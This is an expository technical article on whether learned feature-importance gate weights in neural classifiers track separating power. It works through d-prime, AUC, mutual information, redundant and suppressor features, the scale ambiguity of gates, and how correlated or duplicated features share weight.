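# Do learned feature-importance weights in a neural classifier reflect separating power when features are redundant or correlated?

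## Importance weights, separating power and the kinds of feature

A neural classifier sorts cases into classes, such as diseased and healthy, using numbers called features that describe each case. Some classifiers have a gate, which multiplies each feature by an importance weight before passing it to the rest of the network. Training sets these weights along with the network's other parameters. People then read the weights as a ranking of how much each feature matters, and assume they can drop features with small weights. Most gates compute the weights from trainable numbers, using one of two functions. A sigmoid turns each number separately into a weight between 0 and 1. A softmax makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to 1, so one weight can grow only if others shrink.

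In *Learnable cut flow*, Li and Sun (2025) built a particle physics classifier that separates collisions producing pairs of W bosons (the signal) from ordinary jets of particles (the background). The classifier multiplies each of its six numeric inputs, which include the mass of the jet, by a softmax weight that Li and Sun call the input's "learnable importance". In one experiment, they kept only the three inputs with above-average weights.

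Brain researchers have also read weights this way. *EEGHyena2* (2026) describes a system that decodes text from EEG, the electrical activity that scalp electrodes record. Its sigmoid gate has 840 weights, one for each combination of 8 frequency bands and 105 electrodes. All the weights start at about 0.982, so the gate initially lets nearly everything through. The designers intend the trained gate to be "read as a statement about each band and electrode".

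Using learned weights to measure feature importance assumes that training a network to predict well also reveals which inputs its performance depends on, as Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues point out in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (2026). The weights are appealing mostly because they require no extra training runs, whereas the standard check, removing a feature and retraining from scratch, requires one for each feature. In the paper's test, on a network that estimates the parameters of a brain model, the ranking from the gate's weights tended to run opposite to the ranking from retraining. But we can't call such a weight wrong until we decide what it should measure.

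### How well one feature separates two classes

Feature-importance weights are usually taken to reflect separating power, meaning how well a feature distinguishes the classes. Many papers call this "discriminative power". Its simplest measure is d-prime, the distance between the two class means divided by the standard deviation within a class. Li and Sun's artificial test data are useful examples because every distribution in them has a known formula. Three of their features follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 in both classes. The class means are −1 and 1 for $x_5$, −2 and 2 for $x_1$, and −3 and 3 for $x_6$, so their d-primes are 1, 2 and 3, respectively.

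AUC measures the same thing as a probability. Draw one signal case and one background case at random: the AUC is the chance that the signal case has the higher value, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The letters stand for "area under the curve", and the curve in question, the ROC curve, plots the rate of hits against the rate of false alarms as a threshold moves along the feature. When both classes are Gaussian with equal spread, AUC follows from d-prime. The difference between the two random draws is then Gaussian too, with a mean equal to the gap between the classes and a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single class. The chance that this difference is positive is

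$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A d-prime of 1, 2 or 3 gives an AUC of 0.760, 0.921 or 0.983. (In $x_5$, $x_1$ and $x_6$ the signal has the lower values, so one flips the sign first.) The formula holds up reasonably well on real data. Lin, Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Perceptually-Motivated Assessment of Photographic Consistency in Paired Clinical Photographs*, report a score that separates matched from mismatched pairs of photographs with a d-prime of 2.15. The formula predicts an AUC of 0.936, and they measured 0.928.

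AUC can miss a feature's separating power when the probability of the positive class both rises and falls across the feature's range. Gneiting and Vogel (2018) state in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* that higher values of the feature have to count as stronger evidence for the positive class. They prove that the ROC curve is concave, as it should be, exactly when the probability of the positive class never falls as the feature rises. Many useful features break this condition. *Generalization of the Receiver-Operating Characteristic Curve to Determine the Normal Hemoglobin Range* starts from the example of haemoglobin in pregnancy, where both low and high levels can lead to low birth weight.

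AUC and d-prime both miss the separating power of Li and Sun's feature $x_3$. Its signal centres on 0, and its background splits into two humps at −5 and 5, again with a standard deviation of 2. A random signal value lies above a random background value half the time, so the AUC is 0.5. The class means coincide, so d-prime is 0. Yet classifying values between −3.05 and 3.05 as signal is right 85% of the time, slightly better than the 84% for the best single threshold on $x_1$. The raw value contains the information needed to separate the classes but does not put the cases in a useful order, so replacing it with its distance from zero raises the AUC to 0.926.

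Mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, avoids the problem. It is the average amount by which knowing the feature $X$ reduces uncertainty about the class $Y$, and it equals zero only if the two are statistically independent. With two equally common classes, the initial uncertainty is one bit. The features $x_5$, $x_1$ and $x_6$ remove about 0.16, 0.49 and 0.76 bits of it, and $x_3$ also has mutual information well above zero. However, mutual information is harder to estimate from a finite sample than a mean or a rank order.

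### What a feature adds to the others

So far we have considered how well each feature separates the classes on its own, which is its marginal separating power. Its conditional separating power is how much it adds when all the other features are already known, and the two can differ completely.

Li and Sun made a noisy copy of $x_1$, called $x_{10}$, by multiplying $x_1$ by 0.7 and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1. On its own, $x_{10}$ separates the classes well, with a d-prime of 1.63 and an AUC of 0.875. But all of its information about the class comes from $x_1$, so it adds nothing once $x_1$ is known.

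For two Gaussian features one can work this out exactly. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) gives a formula for the joint d-prime of a pair, which one can rearrange to show what the second feature contributes:

$$d'^2 = d_x'^2 + \frac{(d_y' - \rho\, d_x')^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

$d_x'$ and $d_y'$ are the signed d-primes of the two features alone, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the features within a class. The fraction on the right is the gain from adding $y$ to $x$. For the noisy copy, $\rho$ is 0.81 and $\rho d_x'$ is 1.63, which is exactly the copy's d-prime, so the gain is zero and the joint d-prime stays at 2.

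The formula also shows why correlation and redundancy are different. Suppose two features each have a d-prime of 2. If they are uncorrelated within the classes, their combined d-prime is 2.83. With a correlation of 0.9 it is only 2.05, barely more than either feature alone. But with a correlation of −0.5 it rises to 4, because the noise in one feature partly cancels the noise in the other. A high correlation is a reason to suspect redundancy, but it does not prove it.

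### Five meanings of "no importance"

"Importance" has more meanings than these two. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, classify them by what it would mean for a feature to have no importance, and define five main notions. The last column of the table applies each notion to the noisy copy $x_{10}$ in a data set that also contains $x_1$.

| Notion | A feature has no importance if | The noisy copy |
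|---|---|---|
| Marginal | it is independent of the class, $I(X_j;Y)=0$ | has importance |
| Conditional | it is independent of the class given all the other features, $I(X_j;Y\mid X_{-j})=0$ | has none |
| Risk-based | the best model without it has the same expected loss as the best model with it | has none, if the models can make full use of $x_1$ |
| Functional | the output of a given prediction function never changes with it | depends on the function |
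| Causal | setting it to a different value from outside leaves the distribution of the class as it was | has none |

Raskutti and colleagues also simulate the noisy copy. Their features come in pairs, and the outcome depends on only one member of each pair. The other member is relevant in the marginal sense but irrelevant in the other four senses, so a high importance score for it is correct only in the marginal sense.

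Some of these notions agree under certain conditions, and a measure of one can then stand in for another. Risk-based and conditional importance are zero for the same features if the model family contains the true class probabilities and only those probabilities minimise the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, meets the second condition, but the model family may not meet the first. For example, let $X_1$ be uniform between −1 and 1, and let $X_2$ and the outcome both equal $X_1^2$. $X_2$ adds no information once $X_1$ is known, but a linear model does much worse without $X_2$ because it cannot square $X_1$. How useful a feature is to a model therefore depends partly on what the model can do with the other features, which matters for classifiers that place a simple threshold on each input.

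If an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, its marginal importance is zero exactly when its causal importance is zero. In the physics case, nobody assigns the values at random. The collision produces the measurements, so changing a measured jet mass would not change what kind of collision took place. Every input is therefore causally unimportant, and no importance weight should count as evidence that an input affects the kind of collision.

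If a feature is independent of all the others and has no conditional importance, it also has no marginal importance. But an independent feature with no marginal importance can still have conditional importance. For example, if the features are two fair coin tosses and the class is 1 when they differ, knowing one toss leaves the probability of class 1 at one half, while knowing both determines the class.

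Functional and conditional importance agree only in rather ideal circumstances: the features fix the outcome exactly, the prediction function is the true one and reasonably smooth, and the other features do not already determine the feature in question. Redundancy breaks the last condition, and Raskutti and colleagues give a short counterexample. Let $X_2$ be an exact copy of $X_1$, and let

$$Y = \tfrac{1}{2}X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2.$$

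Each feature adds nothing once the other is known, so neither has any conditional importance. The function $f(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}x_1+\tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ still depends on both. For example, $f(0,0)$ is 0 but $f(2,0)$ is 1. The function $g(x_1,x_2)=x_2$ ignores $x_1$. Since the two features are always equal in the data, $f$ and $g$ make the same prediction for every case that can occur, and they fit any dataset equally well. Yet $X_1$ would seem important to anyone who inspected $f$ and useless to anyone who inspected $g$. This is a problem for interpreting importance weights, because a weight is part of the particular function that training happened to reach.

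### Irrelevant, redundant and suppressor features

An irrelevant feature carries no information about the class, either alone or with other features. Li and Sun's $x_7$ is an example, with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2 in both signal and background.

A redundant feature is informative alone but adds nothing to the other features, like $x_{10}$ beside $x_1$. Redundancy therefore depends on which other features are in the set. Each of two exact copies is redundant while the other is present, but deleting both loses all the information they carried. Because $x_{10}$ is a noisy copy of $x_1$, only $x_{10}$ is redundant. Dropping it leaves the d-prime at 2, whereas dropping $x_1$ lowers the d-prime to 1.63.

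Suppressors have the opposite profile. They have no separating power alone, but they help a classifier cancel noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease whose prevalence depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model that knows a patient's age can correct for it and interpret the blood pressure more accurately. Age therefore improves the prediction despite having no marginal separating power. (In the formula for two features, $d_y'$ is zero but $\rho$ is not, so the gain is positive.) The two coins also have zero marginal and positive conditional power, though neither cancels noise in the other.

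The literature uses these words inconsistently, especially "redundant". Li and Sun label $x_7$ and a similar feature, $x_8$, "Redundant", although both are irrelevant, and they label the feature that is actually redundant, $x_{10}$, "Highly correlated". Their section on robustness to redundancy therefore tests whether the classifier can ignore pure noise, which is much easier than dealing with a duplicate. *Synthetic Data for Feature Selection* (Kamalov, Sulieman and Cherukuri, 2022) uses "redundant" in the standard sense, for negations of relevant yes-or-no features and linear functions of relevant numeric ones. But in its yes-or-no data sets, a "correlated" feature is a copy of the class label with 30% of its values changed at random. To interpret a claim that a method handles redundant or correlated features, readers need to know how those features were generated.

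People who read importance weights as a ranking also want different things from it. A physicist who hopes to record fewer quantities cares about risk-based importance. A researcher looking for signs of a disease wants every high-scoring feature to have a real association with the disease. Haufe and colleagues call this requirement, which concerns marginal power, the statistical association property. The five definitions are not enough for a ranking, because they only separate features with some importance from features with none, and a ranking must also put the important features in the right order.

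Let $w_j$ be the importance weight of feature $j$ at the end of training. Does $w_j$ estimate the feature's marginal separating power, its conditional separating power, how much worse a model would perform without it, or only how one trained function happens to use it? If $w_j$ does not estimate the size of any of these, does it at least rank the features correctly, or come close to zero for the right ones?

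## How the weights are trained, and why the data alone do not fix their size

A gate has one trainable number per feature, called its score, $\alpha_j$. In each training step, the gate turns the scores into importance weights and applies them to the features, and the rest of the network outputs a probability for each class. A loss function compares these probabilities with the true labels, and gradient descent then adjusts every trainable number slightly to lower the loss. The same loss trains the gate and the rest of the network. Because it depends only on the predictions, training does not measure importance directly.

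From here on, $s_j$ stands for the importance weight of feature $j$, and $w_j$ for the ordinary network weight that multiplies the feature next. A sigmoid gate computes

$$s_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j}}.$$

An early example is CancelOut, a 2019 input layer. *Sequential Attention for Feature Selection* (Yasuda, Bateni and colleagues, 2022) describes its sigmoids as "(soft) bitmasks". The weights can all be close to 1 at once, and designers often start them there. *SWIM* (Hu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) trains a sigmoid gate to find which measurements of a robot and its surroundings help predict the robot's actions. Every score starts at 2, which gives a weight of 0.88. The EEG decoder's starting weight of 0.982 corresponds to a score of 4.

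The starting value affects how fast a weight can move. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_j} = s_j(1-s_j)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j},$$

and the factor $s_j(1-s_j)$ is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5, 0.105 for 0.88 and only 0.018 for 0.982. With plain gradient descent, the score behind a weight of 0.982 therefore moves about 14 times more slowly than the score behind a weight of 0.5, given the same slope of the loss. Optimisers that rescale the gradients, such as Adam, weaken this effect.

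Some gates compute new weights for each input instead of using fixed ones. In the brain-model test by Deshmukh and colleagues, a small network takes the seven features of each simulated recording and outputs a weight for each feature. To get one importance score per feature, Deshmukh and colleagues multiply its weight by the absolute value of the standardised feature and average the products over recordings.

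### The fixed budget of a softmax gate

A softmax gate computes

$$s_j = \frac{e^{\alpha_j}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha_k}},$$

so the weights always sum to 1. With $n$ features and equal scores, each weight is $1/n$: 0.167 for the six inputs in Li and Sun's classifier, and 0.0012 if the EEG decoder used a softmax for its 840 weights. A weight of 0.1 is therefore low in one model and enormous in another.

Adding features also shrinks the weights of the existing ones. Three features with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding three more features with scores of 0 lowers the original weights to 0.52, 0.19 and 0.07, though the original scores have not changed. Only the ratios between the original weights stay the same, because $s_i/s_j = e^{\alpha_i-\alpha_j}$ depends only on the scores of the two features being compared. In the study by Deshmukh and colleagues, the seven features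 had importance scores between 0.34 and 0.60 with a sigmoid gate, but between 0.09 and 0.13 with a softmax gate.

The weights share a fixed total, so the gradient for one feature's score depends on how the loss responds to all the features, not just that one.

### Why predictions do not fix the weight

Suppose a feature $x$ enters a classifier only as $s\,w\,x$. The predictions then depend on $s$ and $w$ only through their product $b = s\,w$. This product is 2 when $s=0.5$ and $w=4$, and also when $s=0.1$ and $w=20$. These two classifiers output the same probability for every case, so they have the same loss on any data set, and more data cannot distinguish them. Yet someone reading the importance weights would call the feature five times as important in one classifier as in the other.

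Statisticians have long known that the data alone can leave the size of weights undetermined. Hoff (2016), in *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization*, splits each regression coefficient into two factors and points out that, beyond their product, the values of the factors "are not identifiable from the data".

A softmax does not solve the problem, because it fixes the sum of the importance weights but not how that sum is divided among the features. Suppose two features each have $b=2$. The importance weights could be 0.5 and 0.5, followed by network weights of 4 and 4, or they could be 0.9 and 0.1, followed by 2.22 and 20. Both pairs of importance weights sum to 1, and the predictions are identical.

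A deep network can compensate in the same way. Each feature reaches the hidden units through its own set of first-layer weights. If the gate halves a feature and the network doubles all of that feature's first-layer weights, every later layer receives the same numbers as before. This works whenever a freely trained linear layer directly follows the gate.

Without a gate, the ambiguity can be much smaller. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, consider networks with one output and one hidden layer of tanh units, none of them superfluous. Two such networks of the same size make the same predictions only if swapping hidden units and flipping signs turns one into the other. So only a finite number of weight settings at that size give the same predictions, and each feature's first-layer weights have the same overall size in all of them.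 Adding a gate makes that number infinite.

ReLU units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In networks with these units, one can also multiply all the weights into a unit by a positive constant and divide the weights out of it by the same constant without changing the predictions. If that unit responds mainly to one feature, the change affects that feature's first-layer weights more than the others'. The predictions therefore do not fix even the product $b$ in these networks.

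Hu and colleagues describe the scale problem in their own system, whose loss penalizes the sum of the importance weights. Multiplying all the importance weights by a constant below 1, and dividing the first-layer weights by the same constant, leaves the predictions unchanged and lowers the penalty. They conclude that training does not identify the absolute scale of the importance weights, and that this is harmless because they use only the relative weights. But a single feature's weights can be rescaled in the same way, so their loss does not determine the relative weights either.

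Their tables show how much the ranking can depend on a setting. In a task with two cubes and the mildest penalty, the $y$ coordinates of the cubes had the largest weights, 0.94 each, ahead of the $z$ coordinate of the robot's hand at 0.88. When the penalty was ten times stronger, the hand's coordinate came first with 0.68, and the better-placed cube coordinate was fourth with 0.51. (These are the results for one of the two loss functions they tried.)

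Cut-offs on the absolute weight are even less reliable. In another of their tests, 15 of 22 weights were at least 0.5 after training with the full loss, but none were after training without the term that rewards accurate action predictions. The robot's planning success rate was almost the same with both sets of weights, 75.5% and 75.7%, though they trained each planner only once.

### How the training path sets the weight

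Training does end at some particular weight, and for a simple gate one can calculate which. Let $L(b)$ be the loss as a function of the product, and let $s$ be a free number without a sigmoid or softmax. If the steps of gradient descent are infinitely small, a limit called gradient flow, the two factors follow

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -w\,L'(b), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = -s\,L'(b).$$

Multiplying the first equation by $2s$ and the second by $2w$ gives the same right-hand side, $-2sw\,L'(b)$. So $s^2$ and $w^2$ change at the same rate, and their difference $C = s^2 - w^2$ keeps its starting value throughout training. Combining this with $sw=b$ gives the final weight:

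$$s^2 = \frac{C+\sqrt{C^2+4b^2}}{2}.$$

The table shows where four different starts lead if the loss is lowest at $b=2$.

| Start ($s$, $w$) | $C$ | Final $s$ | Final $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 2 | −3.99 | 0.91 | 2.20 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| 3, 0 | 9 | 3.07 | 0.65 |

All four runs produce the same classifier, but the largest importance weight is more than three times the smallest. A balanced start, with $s$ and $w$ equal in size, has $C=0$ and ends at $s=\sqrt{|b|}$. (This assumes that $w$ starts with the same sign as the final $b$. Otherwise the flow gets stuck at zero.)

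Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for a gate in front of a whole group of weights in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*. Let $\lVert w_j\rVert$ be the square root of the sum of the squared first-layer weights for feature $j$. Without a penalty, $s_j^2-\lVert w_j\rVert^2$ stays constant under gradient flow, whatever the rest of the network looks like. Real training takes finite steps, so the difference drifts, but only slightly if the steps are small.

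The starting scales can also change what a network learns. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows this for hidden neurons rather than input features. The neurons begin with identical features and identical contributions to the output, and differ only in how they split that contribution between incoming and outgoing weights. This split can determine whether several neurons share a learned feature or only one neuron ends up with it, even when the final predictions are the same.

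With a sigmoid gate, the same steps show that $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2-\alpha-e^{\alpha}$ stays constant instead. If $w$ starts at 0 and the importance weight at 0.881, the importance weight ends at 0.888 when the best product is $b=1$ and at 0.905 when it is $b=2$. If the importance weight starts at 0.982, a best product of 2 raises it only to 0.983. Almost all of the compensation happens in $w$, and the final importance weight mostly reflects its starting value. Other optimisers and penalties can move it further, but the person who trains the network chooses those too.

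The size of the weights can also depend on how long training runs. If the classes in the training data do not overlap, a classifier can always lower its cross-entropy loss by making its predictions more extreme. The product $b$ then has no best value, and both factors keep growing until training stops.

### How a penalty sets the weight

Most training procedures use weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the trainable numbers. If it applies equally to both factors, the loss becomes

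$$L(sw) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(s^2+w^2\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The pairs (0.5, 4) and (0.1, 20) now differ: the penalty is about $8.1\lambda$ for one and $200\lambda$ for the other. To find the cheapest pair for a given $b$, write

$$s^2+w^2 = \left(|s|-|w|\right)^2 + 2|b|.$$

The sum is smallest when the factors are equal in size, which again gives $s=\sqrt{|b|}$. The penalty is then $\lambda|b|$, or $2\lambda$ in the example.

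Hoff uses this to prove that minimising the penalised loss over both factors is equivalent to minimising $L(b)+\lambda|b|$ over the product. A penalty on the absolute value of a coefficient is called an L1 penalty, and linear regression with an L1 penalty is the lasso, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero. A squared penalty on $b$ would flatten out near zero, so shrinking a small coefficient to exactly zero would barely reduce the penalty. The L1 penalty keeps the same slope right up to zero, so a coefficient stays nonzero only if it lowers the loss by enough to offset the penalty it adds. A gate with ordinary weight decay can therefore discard features without a penalty designed for that purpose.

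Yasuda and colleagues apply Hoff's result to a simplified, linear version of their feature-selection method, which uses a softmax gate in several rounds. When they replaced the softmax in the full method with other normalised products, the selected features worked about equally well. They suspect that such gates work mainly because of the multiplication rather than the softmax.

The result changes with the number of factors. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) extends it to products of $D$ factors and finds that the squared penalty then acts like a penalty on $|b|^{2/D}$. Kolb and colleagues do the same for groups of weights. Let $\lVert b_j\rVert$ be the length of feature $j$'s first-layer weights after multiplying them by its gate. With one gate per feature, the gate's weight ends at $\lVert b_j\rVert^{1/2}$, and with two gates in a row, their combined weight ends at $\lVert b_j\rVert^{2/3}$.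 Comparing importance weights between models therefore requires knowing how many factors each model used.

Weight decay also takes time to erase the effect of the starting values. With one gate per feature, the difference $s_j^2-\lVert w_j\rVert^2$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$ under gradient flow, where $t$ is the training time. After short training with light weight decay, much of the initial difference can remain.

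If only the importance weights are penalised, the solution with the lowest penalty has tiny importance weights and huge network weights, as in the example from Hu and colleagues. If only the network weights are penalised, the penalty is lowest when a sigmoid gate gives every feature in use a weight close to 1, which removes any ranking among those features. The learned importance weights can therefore depend heavily on whether the optimiser applies weight decay to the gate.

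### Why the size of a coefficient is not separating power

After a balanced start, or with equal weight decay on both factors, the importance weight is the square root of a coefficient's size. In a simple case this does track separating power. For two Gaussian classes with equal standard deviation $\sigma$, the best classifier on one feature has log-odds that are linear in the feature, with a slope of

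$$b = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class means. The size of this slope is d-prime divided by $\sigma$. Li and Sun's features $x_5$, $x_1$ and $x_6$, with d-primes of 1, 2 and 3, have slopes of size 0.5, 1 and 1.5 when each is used alone. A balanced start without a penalty would give them importance weights of 0.71, 1 and 1.22. The order is right, though the feature with three times the d-prime gets only 1.7 times the weight.

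A change of units alone can break the agreement between importance weight and separating power. If $x_1$ is recorded in units a tenth as large, its values become ten times bigger and its slope falls to 0.1. Its importance weight is then 0.32, less than half that of the much weaker $x_5$, even though the AUC and d-prime of $x_1$ have not changed.

Standardising the features puts them on the same scale, but each coefficient still depends on which other features the classifier includes. The noisy copy $x_{10}$ has a slope of size 0.95 when used alone, but a coefficient of zero in the best classifier that also includes $x_1$.

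Weight size also depends on the shape of the relationship between a feature and the class. The background for $x_3$ lies on both sides of the signal, so the best linear coefficient is zero. A network with hidden units can still use the feature, and the size of its first-layer weights then depends on how sharply its output has to change with the feature. For this reason, Wojtas and Chen (2020), in *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning*, object to reading shrunken weights as importance in deep networks. They say theory justifies the practice only for linear models.

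### How different methods treat the ambiguity

Much of the work on gates aimed to select features, and it dealt with the scale problem in several ways, sometimes unintentionally. Deep feature selection, a method from 2016, puts a layer with one weight per feature between the input and the first hidden layer, and adds an L1 penalty on those weights. The penalty does not help with the scale problem if the network's other weights are unpenalised, because they can grow to compensate as the penalised ones shrink.

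*Embedded Methods for Feature Selection in Neural Networks* (Varma, 2020) used a similar layer, started all its weights at 1 and ranked features by the absolute values of their weights after training. Equal starting weights favor no feature, but the final weights still depend on the path training takes. Adding an L1 penalty on the layer barely changed the accuracy with the top 10% of features: from 0.949 to 0.963 on smartphone motion data, from 0.835 to 0.833 on spoken letters and from 0.877 to 0.879 on handwritten digits. However, about a fifth of the selected features differed. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between training runs, which Varma did not measure separately.

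One can also drop the gate and penalise the first-layer weights directly. A plain L1 penalty treats each weight separately, so it removes a feature only if all of that feature's weights happen to reach zero. The group lasso instead penalises the length of each feature's weight vector, which pushes all of the feature's weights to zero together. Because there is no separate importance weight, the first layer has nothing to compensate for.

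Dinh and Ho add a second step, in which features that had small weights in a first fit get a larger penalty. They prove that, with enough data, this step keeps the relevant features and drops the others with a probability close to 1. The proof covers tanh networks with one hidden layer, trained on data that such a network generated. It concerns only which weights are zero, not whether the remaining ones are in the right order.

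LassoNet (2021) adds a direct linear connection from the inputs to the output, in parallel with the network. As Dong and Arık (2023) explain in *SLM*, a feature can have non-zero weights in the network only if its direct connection is active. The direct connection adds to the output instead of multiplying the feature, so enlarging the first-layer weights does not compensate for a smaller direct weight. On six data sets, Kolb and colleagues found that one gate per feature with weight decay often selected worse features than LassoNet, while two or three gates in a row did better at almost every number of features. They tested how well the selected features predict, but not whether gate size ranks them correctly.

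**Exact zeros.** A network can compensate for a small weight but not for a weight of exactly zero. Dong and Arık therefore replace the softmax with sparsemax, which returns the non-negative weights summing to 1 that are closest to the scores. For scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.5, a softmax gives weights of 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12, while sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Multiplying the scores by a larger constant produces more zeros, and with a multiplier of 2.5 only the first feature remains. Dong and Arık adjust this multiplier during training to keep exactly the number of features they want. A zero weight means that the classifier ignores the feature, but the network can still rescale the features that remain.

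Stochastic gates switch features on and off at random during training. Each feature has a trainable probability $p$ of being on, and training minimises the average loss over the random switches plus a penalty on the expected number of features. A small calculation shows why rescaling no longer works. Take one feature $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1, an outcome $y$ with mean 0, and a squared loss. If $c$ is the average of $xy$, the expected loss is

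$$E[(y-zwx)^2] = E[y^2]-2pwc+pw^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The best network weight is $w=c$ whatever the value of $p$, so the network does not compensate for a low probability. The loss is then $E[y^2]-pc^2$. With a penalty of $\lambda p$, the best choice is $p=1$ if $c^2$ exceeds $\lambda$ and $p=0$ if it falls short.

Here $c^2$ is the variance in $y$ that the feature explains, which is much closer to separating power than a coefficient alone. But the trained probability depends only on whether $c^2$ exceeds the penalty. To rank the features, one would have to train with several penalties and note the penalty at which each feature drops out. In practice, stochastic gates use a smooth approximation to the on-off switch, so their probabilities need not reach exactly 0 or 1.

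**Adding noise.** Pad, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *SAND*, leave the loss function alone and add noise to each feature according to its weight:

$$\tilde{x}_j = s_j x_j + (1-s_j)z_j, \qquad \sum_j s_j^2 = k.$$

The $z_j$ are random draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $k$ is the number of features to keep. They note that, without the noise, the first layer would absorb the weights. With the noise, a network that enlarges a weakened feature also enlarges the noise. In linear regression, the noise adds $\sigma^2w_j^2(1-s_j)^2$ to the expected loss for each feature. This is $4\sigma^2$ for the pair (0.5, 4) and $324\sigma^2$ for (0.1, 20), so the two pairs no longer perform equally well.

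The fixed budget then pushes the weights apart. A feature with a slightly higher weight becomes less noisy and therefore more useful, which raises its weight further and leaves less of the budget for the others. In the end about $k$ weights are close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, and Pad and colleagues set the small ones to exactly 0. Like stochastic gates, the method selects features but does not rank the ones it selects.

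**Normalising each gate.** In *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026) study forecasting models in which the effect of one variable passes through gates that depend on other variables. Multiplying a gate by a constant and dividing the effect by the same constant leaves the forecast unchanged, which is the same ambiguity as before. They require each gate to average 1 over the data and prove that this fixes the scale. Recovering all the gates and effects uniquely also requires conditions on the model and the data, including that the variables fill a region of full dimension instead of lying on a line or surface.

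This works because their gates vary from case to case. A fixed importance weight that has to average 1 is always 1, so all the information about size is in the network weights. Normalising a gate like that of Deshmukh and colleagues, whose weights differ between recordings, would remove each weight's average level, so people could interpret only its variation.

Normalising also does not determine how weight is split between correlated variables. Suppose two gates are proportional to $e^{a x_1}$ and $e^{c x_2}$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Their product depends only on $a+c$, so setting $(a, c)$ to (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) gives the same forecasts, and each gate can still average 1. In simulations with 25,000 time points, Kuskova and colleagues never identified the correct gating variables in ten runs when the correlation between two of them was 0.99 or 1.

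## How correlated and duplicated features share or lose weight

A joint architecture feeds all the weighted features into one network and trains it with one loss. A feature's importance weight therefore depends on the other features as well as on its own separating power, even when there are only two features.

### Two correlated features

Suppose two features are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The class means are 2 apart on the first feature and 1 apart on the second, so the d-primes are 2 and 1. If $r$ is the correlation between the features within a class, the best classifier has log-odds that are linear in the features, with coefficients

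$$b_1=\frac{2-r}{1-r^2},\qquad b_2=\frac{1-2r}{1-r^2}.$$

| $r$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | AUC of the second feature alone | AUC of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.760 | 0.943 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.760 | 0.921 |
| 0.8 | 3.33 | −1.67 | 0.760 | 0.943 |

The second feature separates the classes equally well in all three rows, because changing $r$ does not change its distribution. But its coefficient falls to zero and then grows with the opposite sign.

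At $r=0.5$ the second feature is redundant. Within a class, a case that is 2 units higher on the first feature is on average 1 unit higher on the second. The classes differ by these same amounts, so the first feature accounts for the whole gap on the second. At $r=0.8$, a case that is 2 units higher on the first feature is on average 1.6 units higher on the second, but the gap between the classes is still only 1. Among cases with the same value of the first feature, those in the positive class therefore tend to have lower values of the second, and its coefficient is negative. The classifier uses the second feature to cancel noise in the first, much as it would use a suppressor.

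Sigmoid and softmax gate weights are always positive, so they don't show the coefficient's change of sign, which the network weight carries instead. If the importance weight is the square root of the coefficient's absolute value, as it is after a balanced start, the second feature gets weights of 1, 0 and 1.29 in the three rows.

These weights reflect conditional separating power more closely than marginal separating power, but not exactly. The second feature adds $b_2^2(1-r^2)$ to the squared d-prime of the pair, where $1-r^2$ is the share of its within-class variance that the first feature cannot predict. This gain is 1 at both $r=0$ and $r=0.8$, although the coefficient is two thirds larger at $r=0.8$. With two standardised features, the factor $1-r^2$ is the same for both, so the coefficients still rank them correctly. With three or more, the factor usually differs between features, and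 a feature that closely resembles another can have a large coefficient while adding little.

High correlation also makes the individual coefficients hard to estimate. In linear regression with two standardised features with correlation $r$, the sampling variance of $b_1+b_2$ is proportional to $2/(1+r)$, and that of $b_1-b_2$ to $2/(1-r)$. At $r=0.99$ the variance of the difference is 199 times that of the sum. A data set can therefore give a good estimate of the total weight of two similar features but a very poor estimate of how that weight is divided between them.

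### Exact copies

If the second feature is an exact copy of the first, the data determine only the sum of their coefficients. The coefficient pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, −1) give the same prediction for every case, so which pair the model learns depends only on the training rule. The table shows the value of three penalties for each pair.

| Penalty | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, −1) | Lowest for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
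| Sum of $b_j^2$ | 4 | 2 | 10 | an even split |
| Sum of $\lvert b_j\rvert$ | 2 | 2 | 4 | any split without opposite signs |
| Sum of $\lvert b_j\rvert^{2/3}$ | 1.59 | 2 | 3.08 | all the weight on one copy |

The squared penalty produces an even split because

$$b_1^2+b_2^2=\tfrac12(b_1+b_2)^2+\tfrac12(b_1-b_2)^2,$$

and only the second term depends on the split. With $k$ copies, each gets $1/k$ of the total.

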